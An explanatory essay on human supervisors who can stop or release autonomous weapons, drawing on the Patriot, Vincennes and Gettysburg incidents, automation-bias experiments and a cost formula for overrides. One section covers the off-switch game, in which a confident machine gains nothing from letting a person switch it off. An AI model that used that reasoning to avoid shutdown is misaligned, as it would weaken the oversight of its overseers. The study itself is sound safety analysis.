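Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Levin, a technology company co-founder, argue that modern encryption makes a secure one-way abort link possible. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* says that a new American fail-safe review ended in 2024, but NTI's *Nuclear Use Authority* still says that nuclear-armed missiles cannot be recalled or aborted after launch.

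The military's objection is weaker for a loitering munition. Deterrence might collapse if an enemy could disable a whole nuclear arsenal, but a stolen code for one munition would disable only that munition. The danger is greater if one command can halt fifty of them. Frankel suggested splitting each code between separate centres so that a spy in one centre could not use it. He allowed ten minutes for a missile to receive its code, but a supervisor with 14.7 seconds to stop a dive would hardly have time to get a second centre's agreement.

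## How well human supervisors catch errors

Two rates describe how well a supervisor chooses which attacks to stop. The *catch rate* is the share of wrongful engagements that the supervisor stops, and the *false-stop rate* is the share of rightful engagements that the supervisor stops. A supervisor who stops every attack has a catch rate of 100% but makes the weapon useless. Stopping attacks at random would make the two rates equal, so a supervisor's judgement helps only if the catch rate is higher than the false-stop rate.

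Wartime records rarely show how often human supervisors catch errors, because a crew that destroys a friendly aircraft will face an inquiry, while a crew that notices the mistake in time may leave no record. The best-known figures come from the US Army's Patriot air-defence system in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements, nine against enemy ballistic missiles and two that destroyed allied aircraft. The two wrongful engagements were 18% of the total, but that figure leaves out any false targets that crews recognised and let pass, so it doesn't show how often they caught errors.

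### Automation bias, vigilance and skill

John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, defines *automation bias* as unwarranted over-reliance on automation. It can lead to errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not alert them, and errors of commission, in which they follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. If a weapon fires unless someone stops it, either error results in nobody stopping it.

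*Loss of vigilance* is the decline in attention during a long watch in which almost nothing happens. Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory to study the Patriot shootdowns, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Even over short periods, people miss more errors when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images like those at an airport checkpoint. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

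Supervisors can also gradually lose the skills they need to catch errors. According to an Army briefing after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the sky had "atrophied".

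A more reliable machine can make all three problems worse. Suppose a crew sees two targets a day and the software misidentifies one in a thousand. The crew will encounter a mistake about once every 500 days, and its members may have moved to other jobs by then.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, and the operator can still abort the missile in flight. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and targets are harder to identify. Early studies found the automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army at first told units not to use it. But ballistic missiles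 left too little time for any other mode, and apparent success against Iraqi Scuds in 1991 led the Army to trust the automatic mode.

On 22 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The jet met the computer's criteria for such missiles. These criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on missile models from all over the world. The crew sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

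The British inquiry (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, 2004) found that the jet would probably have survived if the Patriot crew had waited, because the computer would have reclassified it as its path changed. But if the jet had been a missile, as the computer first classified it, waiting could have killed them. They also had few ways to check what the computer had detected. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had no codes for the unencrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) mode that all coalition aircraft used. The encrypted mode worked on their equipment, but the Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display.

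To check each target again before firing, some units then left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference created a false ballistic missile on the display. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile but found a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, whom *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) names as Lieutenant Nathan White.

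The people in charge could have prevented this by switching the batteries to semi-automatic mode, questioning the false track or aborting the interceptor. An Army board thought the director had enough evidence to abort it and recommended a reprimand, which Hawley considers hindsight. The standby arrangement had turned an ordinary preparatory order into a decision to fire, and the director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

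*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) applies a general theory of accidents to the Tornado case. Under this theory, anyone controlling a process needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe and an accurate understanding of the process. A stop button provides only a way to act. The Tornado crew could act but observe very little. The director in the F/A-18 case could also act, but misunderstood what the order would do.

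### What the inquiries and Hawley concluded

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, criticised the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, the poor sharing of information between air defences, and Patriot's largely automatic operation. The coalition flew 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of the main campaign, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. The two shootdowns of friendly aircraft amount to one for roughly every 20,000 friendly flights. Because friendly aircraft so greatly outnumbered enemy targets, even this seemingly low error rate meant that almost a fifth of the American engagements were against friendly aircraft.

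The same imbalance makes a missing IFF reply weak evidence. If 1% of friendly flights failed to reply, there would be 410 such flights and nine enemy missiles, so on that evidence alone, a target that didn't reply would be friendly about 98% of the time. The flight path matters too, but under the software's criteria a landing jet could resemble a missile.

Hawley's team traced the shootdowns to decisions made years earlier. Designers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators, without checking whether people could do it. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified targets, but training and operating procedures did not reflect this. According to Hawley, the culture around Patriot encouraged crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. He had warned about such problems in an unpublished 1992 paper, and an investigator later told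 him that he had predicted everything that happened.

The Defense Science Board recommended more operator oversight and control, and Hawley's team also wanted soldiers to make the final decision. But Hawley later argued in *Patriot Wars* that people are very poor at watching an automated system and intervening when it fails, and that expecting them to do so reliably is often unreasonable. He added that a badly trained crew makes an automated weapon fully automatic in practice. Both recommendations could be right, but giving operators more authority will not help them catch many more errors unless they also have better information and more practice.

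### When people misread correct data

Errors can also come from the people operating a system. On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus with 290 people aboard, over the Persian Gulf about seven minutes after takeoff. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported a descending F-14 fighter, and the captain fired two missiles.

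The crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 after mistaking the airliner for an attacking fighter. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed and that stress and unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major part in the mistake. The crew had expected an attack and interpreted the data to match. The large screens also omitted altitude, so operators had to compare successive numbers on a small console to tell whether the aircraft was climbing.

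The Patriot crews accepted a machine's false classification, whereas the Vincennes crew misidentified an aircraft despite having mostly accurate data. It would have helped if the Vincennes crew had trusted the recorded altitude more and if the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had been more doubtful of the symbol on the screen. Neither case supports a general instruction to trust computers less. People with doubts also have to get them across to the person who decides whether to fire. An officer aboard the Vincennes called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the commander of a nearby frigate, the Sides, had judged it harmless, but neither stopped the attack.

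In 1983, a Soviet officer correctly doubted an automated warning of a nuclear attack. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* describes the night of 26 September, when a Soviet satellite system called Oko reported an American missile launch, and soon reported five missiles. Tensions were high because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard three weeks earlier. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the false alarm.

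Petrov did not control any missiles, and nobody knows whether Soviet leaders would have retaliated if he had reported an attack. But the case still suggests what helps a supervisor catch a false alarm. Petrov knew that Oko was new and did not fully trust it. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and ground radars, which work differently from a satellite, had not confirmed the launch. He also had a little time. If the attack had been real, though, the same doubt would have delayed the warning.

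### The Gettysburg shootdown

A more recent case involved both faulty equipment and human mistakes. In December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, hours after Houthi forces in Yemen had attacked the ships with drones and missiles. One crew ejected before a missile destroyed their jet. The other missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. The Gettysburg's captain had decided to fire, so requiring human approval did not prevent the attack.

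The crew of USS Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and most of their sources of information were degraded that night. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's IFF was not working and the crew on watch did not know it. The Link 16 data network, which shares aircraft positions, had failed repeatedly. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and a radar aircraft overhead was having problems.

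Warnings came quickly. A lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly symbols on a supposed missile, and someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Yet Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), citing the Navy's investigation, reports that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The 33 seconds allowed for a stop in the worked example of a ship's gun looks optimistic by comparison. The ship launched its two missiles within about a minute, so even protecting the second jet would have required a stop order almost at once.

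U.S. Fleet Forces Command's official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists as causes too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" (colleagues challenging a bad decision) on the cruiser Gettysburg, and poor cohesion across the strike group. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, which probably made these problems worse.

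### What experiments have measured

In experiments, researchers know which of a computer's recommendations are wrong, so they can measure how often people catch the errors. Mary Cummings reviewed research on decision aids in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004) and concluded that people who accept a computer's solution tend to ignore contrary information or stop looking for it, and that time pressure can make this worse.

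One of the clearest experiments is *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), in which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task. All had accurate instruments, and some also had a computer aid that usually gave correct prompts and advice. When the aid failed to flag an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When its advice contradicted the instruments, students followed it about 65% of the time. At that rate, people supervising a weapon would catch roughly 35% of its errors, even with correct information in front of them.

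The students were not trained operators, and nobody's life was at stake. But in *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found automation bias in professional pilots too, and two-person crews did no better than pilots working alone. The crew result is evidence against the idea that a second supervisor at the same screen provides an independent check.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on simulated decisions to kill, one with 135 students and another online with 423 people. Participants controlled a simulated armed drone. They briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember whether one of them, now unmarked, was an enemy. After they answered, a robot gave a randomly chosen assessment, and they could change their answer before deciding whether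 to fire.

When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification in 58% of cases in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their original answers had been right about 70% of the time. If someone who is right 70% of the time changes 60% of contradicted answers, whether or not they were right, accuracy in those cases falls to 46% (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6). Random advice can therefore lead people to fire at civilians they would have spared and to spare enemies they had correctly identified.

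Holbrook's participants took a memory test designed to leave them uncertain, and they had no other evidence to consult, whereas a weapon's supervisor may have video, maps and radio reports. But the participants formed their own view before hearing the robot's, while a supervisor usually sees the machine's classification first. Asking supervisors to judge an image before seeing the label may not prevent deference, because the participants made their own judgment first and still deferred to the robot.

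In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, sometimes with advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Over-reliance was greatest among people with a little knowledge of AI and levelled off among those with the most. How hard the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be also affected whether people changed their answers.

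The participants were members of the public answering a survey, so the results do not show how often soldiers would catch errors. The study also measured people's existing knowledge of AI rather than teaching them about it, and those who know more about AI may differ in other ways. Still, the pattern suggests that a short course could make operators comfortable with a system without making them good at spotting its mistakes. The Army board similarly complained that Patriot crews had learned "rote drills" instead of how to exercise judgement.

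Together, the experiments make it unlikely that a supervisor who mostly sees correct recommendations and has little time would catch nearly every error. They do not justify assuming the same catch rate for every weapon. A student's 35% catch rate is weak evidence of how well a rested operator would do with a clear view of an ambulance and a minute to think.

### Why supervisors share the weapon's errors

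Even an attentive supervisor without automation bias can make the same mistake as the machine if both depend on the same data. Fog that hides an ambulance from the munition's camera also hides it from a person watching the video. A display can make errors harder to catch by leaving out the original data. Patriot's control station presents the computers' conclusions as icons, as MIT Technology Review explains. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw the symbol for a missile, and they could not have learned that it was a jet by studying the symbol more closely.

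A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the software misses 10% of ambulances and a supervisor, working separately, also misses 10%. The supervisor's catch rate depends on whether they miss the same ones:

| Cause of the misses | Ambulances both miss | Supervisor's catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely separate causes | 1% | 90% |
| Half from images that neither can read | about 5.3% | about 47% |
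| All from images that neither can read | 10% | 0% |

In all three cases the supervisor is equally accurate overall, so testing the supervisor alone would give the same result each time and could badly overstate how much protection the supervisor and software together provide. Testers need to measure how often people catch the specific mistakes the software makes.

A supervisor who sees the same image as the classifier can still help, because people may interpret it differently. In the radar recognition experiments, a network often identified vehicles from the background, which a trained analyst might recognise as irrelevant. People also use context that a classifier lacks. Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* gives the example of a driver who has the right of way but waits because an approaching cyclist is avoiding eye contact. Similarly, a supervisor might realise that a vehicle stopping beside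 people on stretchers is probably an ambulance, even if its red cross is unreadable.

### Which remedies help

The evidence that training reduces these errors is mixed. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) found that teaching students about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not omission. In the study of professional pilots, neither such training nor prompts to verify the computer's information had a measurable effect. A warning about bias may be too general to help someone recognise a particular false target.

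Practice on difficult cases seems more promising. After 2003, the Army added incidents like the shootdowns to Patriot training and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. Hawley's team also built a demonstration course around repeated practice with expert instructors. It gave positive results, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), but the Army bought more training equipment and adopted little of the method. Under ordinary personnel rules, soldiers also moved to new jobs before they became proficient. In 2017, Hawley reported that the same kinds of error still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

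Forces could insert false targets into exercises without telling the crew which ones they are. Airport security similarly adds fictitious weapons to X-ray images. This would keep errors frequent enough for crews to notice and give the force a measured catch rate, which it badly needs. The exercises would have to include real targets too, or crews could score well by stopping everything. Live launchers would have to be switched off.

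Displays of a system's uncertainty can help supervisors catch errors when the displays update with the situation. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested 30 pilots with a computer aid that diagnosed ice on a simulated aircraft. Pilots who saw continuously updated information about the aid's confidence had fewer stalls than pilots who knew only its overall reliability, and they were more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working.

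But a confidence score would falsely reassure the supervisor if the software gave a wrong classification a high score, as it can when its library has gaps. Showing the reasons for a classification may be better. If the Patriot crew had known that an ordinary descent could meet the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, they would have had a specific reason to wait, although they would still have feared a real missile.

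Giving each supervisor fewer weapons reduces their workload. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel each redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight towards urgent targets. This is much closer to military supervision than most of these experiments. Performance and awareness of the situation fell significantly with 16 missiles. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that people start to do much worse when they are busy more than about 70% of the time.

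This does not show that one person can safely supervise 12 weapons of other kinds, because the participants were redirecting missiles and did not have to spot protected vehicles such as ambulances. Assigning each person only one weapon would not eliminate errors either. The crew in the Tornado case had a single threatening target and still misjudged it, and a supervisor with almost nothing to do may lose vigilance.

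Requiring operators to approve an attack protects against distraction but not against misplaced trust. After the shootdowns, the Army added a feature to Patriot called Weapon Safe, which makes operators explicitly approve an engagement. It replaced the standby arrangement that had failed in the F/A-18 case. An operator who believes a false classification can still approve the attack, as the Gettysburg's captain did.

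Getting permission from a distant authority can also take too long. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively removed them from combat, because ballistic missiles often arrive before anyone can get permission. No more missiles came in 2003, so the restriction did no harm. If another salvo had come, it could have prevented a small number of wrongful firings but caused a larger number of failures to fire at real threats.

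Independent sensors address the shared errors most directly. A link to another radar might have helped the crew that shot down the Tornado, and the British inquiry thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board also recommended safe return corridors, where an aircraft's position helps identify it even if its IFF fails. An enemy might also use the corridor, so position alone cannot prove that an aircraft is friendly.

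A second source protects people only while it works, so the crew must know when it fails. The British inquiry's reviewer recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of failure. The Gettysburg's crew needed similar checks and warnings on the ship. Since that incident, the Navy has spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, including one in how it works with IFF that also affected other ships.

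In the ambulance example, a second drone viewing the radar from another side would help the supervisor more than a sharper screen for the munition's own camera. The supervisor should see the second drone's video as well as its classification, because if both machines use the same recognition software, matching labels may result from the same mistake.

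## Weighing prevented harm against lost correction

A supervisor who can stop a weapon will prevent some wrongful strikes and block some that should have gone ahead. Whether this reduces harm overall depends on how often each happens and how much harm each kind of error does. A short formula can combine these quantities. Nobody knows their values for a real weapon, but testing the formula with invented values still shows which quantities matter most.

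### What a stop override is worth

When a munition's own checks have passed an attack, the value of being able to stop that attack is

*V* = *a* [*q* *c* *H* − (1 − *q*) *w* *M*] − *K*

- *q* is the chance that the engagement is wrongful even though it passed the checks.
- *a* is the chance that the operator can act in time.
- *c* and *w* are the catch rate and the false-stop rate of an operator who has enough time.
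- *H* is the harm of a wrongful fire, and *M* is the harm of a wrongful hold.
- *K* is each engagement's share of the standing cost of the channel, such as radio signals that reveal the weapon's position.

The first term in the brackets is the harm the operator prevents, and the second is the harm the operator causes.

All the numbers that follow are invented. The operator can act in time in half of all engagements, and then stops 40% of the wrongful ones and 5% of the rightful ones. A wrongful fire does 100 units of harm and a wrongful hold does 10. If 2% of engagements are wrongful,

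*V* = 0.5 × (0.02 × 0.4 × 100 − 0.98 × 0.05 × 10) − *K* = 0.155 − *K*

This gain is small and fragile. If the operator stopped 9% of rightful attacks, *V* would be negative even if the channel itself had no drawbacks.

Better recognition software could make the override do more harm than good. If it cuts *q* to 0.5%, *V* falls to about −0.15, even before subtracting the channel's cost. This happens even if the operator performs as well as before, because there are 199 rightful attacks for every wrongful one, and even rare false stops then do more harm than the catches prevent. The operator may also get worse, because people miss more errors when errors are rare. If the catch rate halved to 20%, *V* would be about −0.20.

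The chance of acting in time, *a*, scales the benefit or harm of the operator's judgement but cannot turn one into the other. For a system that shoots down rockets within a second, *a* is close to zero, so the override has almost no benefit, while its disadvantage, *K*, remains.

A late stop can work when a person has a clear view. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, describes a case from the 1999 Kosovo air war in which an American F-15E crew was steering a missile by its camera towards a suspected Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer guiding the missile steered it into an empty field several hundred metres away. That probably saved one church, but a stop can save much more if the same error is about to happen again.

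### When one mistake predicts the next

Fifty munitions share a target library, and one of them hits an ambulance. Their supervisors discover that the library lists the ambulance's chassis as a missile launcher, and they estimate that half of the remaining attacks would be wrongful. With *q* at 0.5 and the other numbers unchanged, *V* is about 9.9 before subtracting the channel's cost, which is 64 times the value of *V* when *q* is 0.02.

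The supervisors can do better still by halting every munition. That stops all the wrongful attacks and all the rightful ones, so *c* and *w* both become 1 and *V* rises to 22.5. Leaving out the channel's cost, the invented numbers give three ranges:

| Chance that an engagement is wrongful | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below 1.2% | Let the weapons attack |
| 1.2% to 13.7% | Judge each attack |
| Above 13.7% | Halt them all |

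Judging each attack becomes worthwhile when *q*/(1 − *q*) exceeds *wM*/*cH*. A complete halt becomes better when *q*/(1 − *q*) exceeds (1 − *w*)*M*/(1 − *c*)*H*.

A wrongful attack does not always reveal its cause, but it is still evidence about that cause. Suppose one batch of munitions in 50 has a fault that makes half of its attacks wrongful, while in the other batches 0.5% of attacks are wrongful. If a batch's first attack is wrongful, the chance that the batch is faulty rises from 2% to about 67%, and the chance that the next attack is wrongful rises to about 34%, which is enough to justify a halt. If the first 29 attacks go well and the thirtieth is wrongful, the error is almost certainly an isolated one, because a faulty batch would have produced a wrongful attack much sooner. Supervisors can only reason like this if somebody checks the result of each attack.

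How supervisors use the power therefore matters as much as whether they have it. With these batches, supervisors who judge every attack individually, and never change their approach, gain an average of 0.05 per engagement. Supervisors who leave ordinary attacks alone but halt faulty batches gain up to 0.45. (They gain less in practice, since some attacks will happen before anyone recognises the fault.)

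Repeated failure is also Scharre's main concern. He defines *damage potential* as the harm a failed weapon could do before a human could correct it. This depends on how dangerous the weapon's task is, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how long correction would take. He argues that armed forces should add up the damage potential of all weapons of the same type in operation, because identical weapons are likely to contain the same software flaw.

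Scharre illustrates this with four anti-radar weapons that share a seeker and a targeting fault:

| Weapon | What the fault can do |
|---|---|
| HARM, a missile that an operator fires at a known or likely radar | Hit one wrong target during a flight of about four and a half minutes |
| Harpy, a munition that searches by itself | Hit one wrong target, but with more than two and a half hours to find it |
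| Reusable drone whose operator approves each target | Hit a wrong target if the operator approves it, after which the operator can refuse further attacks |
| Reusable drone that attacks by itself | Hit one wrong target after another until it runs out of missiles |

A shared software fault can cause sudden, complete failure. When eight American F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, all of their onboard computer systems shut down. The crossing was foreseeable, but testing had not revealed the problem.

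People, by contrast, rarely all make the same mistake. Scharre compares a human who approves each attack to a circuit breaker in a financial market. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, in which automated trading played at least some part, the Dow Jones index lost almost a tenth of its value within minutes. Regulators responded with rules that pause trading after a sudden fall. Nobody can pause a war in the same way, so armed forces have to create their own safeguards.

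He applies the argument to the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. The crews failed to prevent either shootdown but regained control afterwards, whereas a Patriot that nobody could halt might have kept misidentifying jets as missiles. The danger continued after the British Tornado was lost, and a day later an American F-16 pilot destroyed the radar of a Patriot battery that had locked on to his jet. Still, regaining control after the first shootdown did not prevent the second.

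The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* points out that armed forces have a selfish reason to care about human override, since autonomous weapons could attack their own troops faster than people can intervene.

### The same sum for release

A release override applies to attacks that the weapon has refused. Let *r* be the chance that a refused attack was in fact rightful, *b* the chance that the operator can act in time, *g* the chance of releasing a rightful attack and *u* the chance of releasing a wrongful one. The value per refusal is

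*V*ᵣ = *b* [*r* *g* *M* − (1 − *r*) *u* *H*] − *K*ᵣ

When an operator releases a weapon that is holding fire, the two harms are the reverse of those for a stop. A correct release prevents a wrongful hold, and a mistaken one causes a wrongful fire. If a wrongful fire does ten times as much harm as a wrongful hold, a release has to meet a much higher standard than a stop.

In the earlier illustration, half of the refused attacks were lawful, and the operator released 80% of those and 20% of the rest. With harms of 100 and 10, and an operator who always has time, the results are:

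| Who can release, and what is at stake | Value before the channel's cost | Share of refusals that must be mistaken to break even |
|---|---|---|
| One person, ordinary target | −6 | 71% |
| Two people who judge independently, ordinary target | 1.2 | 38% |
| One person, and a wrongful hold is as harmful as a wrongful fire | 30 | 20% |

The last row could describe a radar guiding missiles at a crewed aircraft, and it supports a quick release in such cases. The second row assumes that both people have time to decide. If they decide in time for only one refusal in ten, the gain is 0.12, and a modest risk that an enemy could forge the release command would cancel it.

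### The off-switch game

Computer scientists have studied a more general version of this problem, in which a machine can choose whether to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It has in mind an action worth *U* to the human, where *U* may be negative. It has three choices:

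1. It can act at once, which is worth *U*.
2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. It can announce the action and wait, and the human then either allows it or switches the robot off.

Let π(*U*) be the probability that the human allows an action worth *U*. The gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two choices, is

Δ = E[π(*U*) *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

where E means the average over the robot's uncertainty about *U*. If the human allows every good action and stops every bad one, Δ is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action could be either good or bad, because the human's decision then tells it something it did not know. A robot that is certain about *U* gains nothing from waiting, and loses by it if the human might make a mistake.

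The munition fits this scheme if a rightful attack is worth 10 and a wrongful one −100. At a *q* of 2%, attacking at once is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8 on average, and waiting for the supervisor from the first example is worth 0.98 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.02 × 0.6 × 100 = 8.11. The difference of 0.31 is the bracketed quantity in the formula for *V*. When *q* is above 9.1%, holding is the better choice without a human, and Δ becomes the value of letting a human release the munition. Across both cases, Δ is positive only when *q* is between 1.2% and 13.7%, the same range in which judging each attack was the best policy, because outside it this supervisor is too unreliable to improve on a fixed rule.

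Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general condition on human reliability. They model a person who errs mostly when little is at stake, with π(*U*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/β)). A β close to zero describes a perfect judge, and a very large β describes someone tossing a coin. If the robot's uncertainty about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(*C*)

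Here Pr(*C*) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess, and π′(*U*) measures how quickly the human's willingness to allow an action rises with its value. The result follows from an identity for normal distributions, E[*U*π(*U*)] = μE[π(*U*)] + σ²E[π′(*U*)]. The second term in Δ is what the robot would lose if the human pressed the switch at random, and the first is what the human's judgement adds. Waiting is worthwhile only if

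E[π′(*U*)] > |μ| Pr(*C*) / σ²

An off switch is most useful when the machine is very unsure and the person judges well. As an example of the opposite case, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch.

Designers can't avoid the condition by making every machine less certain than its evidence warrants. That makes a machine easier to correct but less useful, as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also finds. Too much certainty is probably the more urgent problem for weapons. Recognition software that confidently mistakes an unfamiliar vehicle for a familiar one makes *q* look very small, and if a designer trusts the software, they will conclude that the supervisor adds nothing.

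The game is much simpler than an attack. It involves a single decision, and only the human can provide further information, whereas a munition can circle and look again. The game also has no penalty for waiting, but a munition that waits for consent may lose its target or its radio link.

### Unknown inputs

One objection to this arithmetic is that nobody can supply the inputs. Scharre himself advises officials to distrust any confident estimate of the risk from an autonomous weapon. He cites the physicist Richard Feynman, who found after the Challenger disaster that NASA's estimates of the chance of losing a space shuttle ranged from 1 in 100 among engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. NASA lost a second shuttle fewer than 100 missions later, so the engineers were probably closer.

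Testing can narrow the range, but slowly. To be 95% confident that *q* is below 1.2%, a force would need about 240 engagements in a row without a wrongful one, and the result would hold only for conditions like those of the tests. No number of test flights over Nevada would have revealed the F-22's date-line fault. The weapon also keeps changing. *Stepping back from the brink* (Sauer, 2021) notes that each software update can introduce new errors, including ones caused by new code interacting with old.

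Small probabilities are also easy to misread. A weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking friendly forces in each encounter would be expected to do so 100 times in a campaign with a million encounters. High rates can mislead too. If Patriot's 18% rate in 2003 is read as an estimate of *q*, it falls in the range where a halt is best, but eleven engagements are far too few for a reliable estimate, and a missed ballistic missile may do as much harm as a lost jet.

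Some organisations achieve very low accident rates. The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It then started a strict safety programme called SUBSAFE, and by 2003 it had never lost a submarine that the programme had certified. Scharre doubts that many armed forces could apply the same rigour to every autonomous weapon, and that doubt seems right for munitions that a country builds by the tens of thousands.

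Defenders of the calculation can reply that a force that decides for or against an override has already guessed at these quantities, and is better off writing its guesses down. The force can also measure some of them, for instance by running exercises with planted false targets.

Not knowing *q* is itself a reason to keep a rarely used override. If supervisors intervene only on evidence of a shared fault, a force loses at most about *K* by having the channel and gains a lot when a batch is bad. The argument fails only where *K* is large, for example if the channel gives an enemy a way to disable the whole force.

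### Harms that do not share a scale

The formula also puts dead civilians and surviving enemy radars on one scale, so somebody has to choose how much worse one is than the other. If a wrongful hold is as bad as a wrongful fire, judging each attack is worthwhile only when more than 11% of attacks are wrongful. If a wrongful fire is a hundred times worse, the threshold falls to about 0.12%. Two honest analysts with the same test data could reach opposite conclusions because one was thinking of an ambulance crew that might be hit and the other of a pilot whom a surviving radar might endanger.

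The law rejects some of these trades altogether. No amount of military advantage makes it lawful to aim an attack at civilians, but in the formula a large enough *M* would justify almost anything. It is sensible to apply the law first and use the formula only to choose among designs that satisfy it, such as two lawful munitions. Used this way, the formula cannot show that an unlawful munition is worth having.

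*V* leaves out some consequences that extend beyond any single engagement. An article from NDU Press (2017), the US National Defense University's publisher, acknowledges that states may become more willing to go to war or use lethal force when fewer of their own soldiers are at risk. A reassuring stop button could add to that willingness.

Sauer, a political scientist who favours a legal duty to keep weapons under human control, is more worried about escalation. Autonomous weapons on opposing sides could react to each other in ways neither side foresaw, and the fighting could spread before people could intervene. A larger *H* partly accounts for this in the formula. If one wrongful strike during a crisis could do 10,000 units of harm instead of 100, *V* is about 9.8 even when only 0.5% of attacks are wrongful. A weapon may therefore need an override when patrolling a tense border, even if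 it doesn't need one in the middle of a war.

### Compared with human soldiers

Supporters of autonomous weapons can object that *V* makes the wrong comparison. It compares the same weapon with and without human override, but a commander who is allowed neither version will use pilots, infantry or unguided shells instead, and these also kill the wrong people.

Lee defends this reasoning in *An Ethics Framework for Autonomous Weapon Systems*. A professor of applied ethics and former Royal Air Force chaplain, he holds that the ethics of war means choosing the better over the worse, since good options are rarely available. In his framework, killing by an autonomous weapon can even be morally necessary if it leads to less harm than would otherwise occur. If so, a rule that makes an autonomous weapon unusable under jamming has a drawback that is easy to overlook, which is any harm done by whatever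 replaces the weapon.

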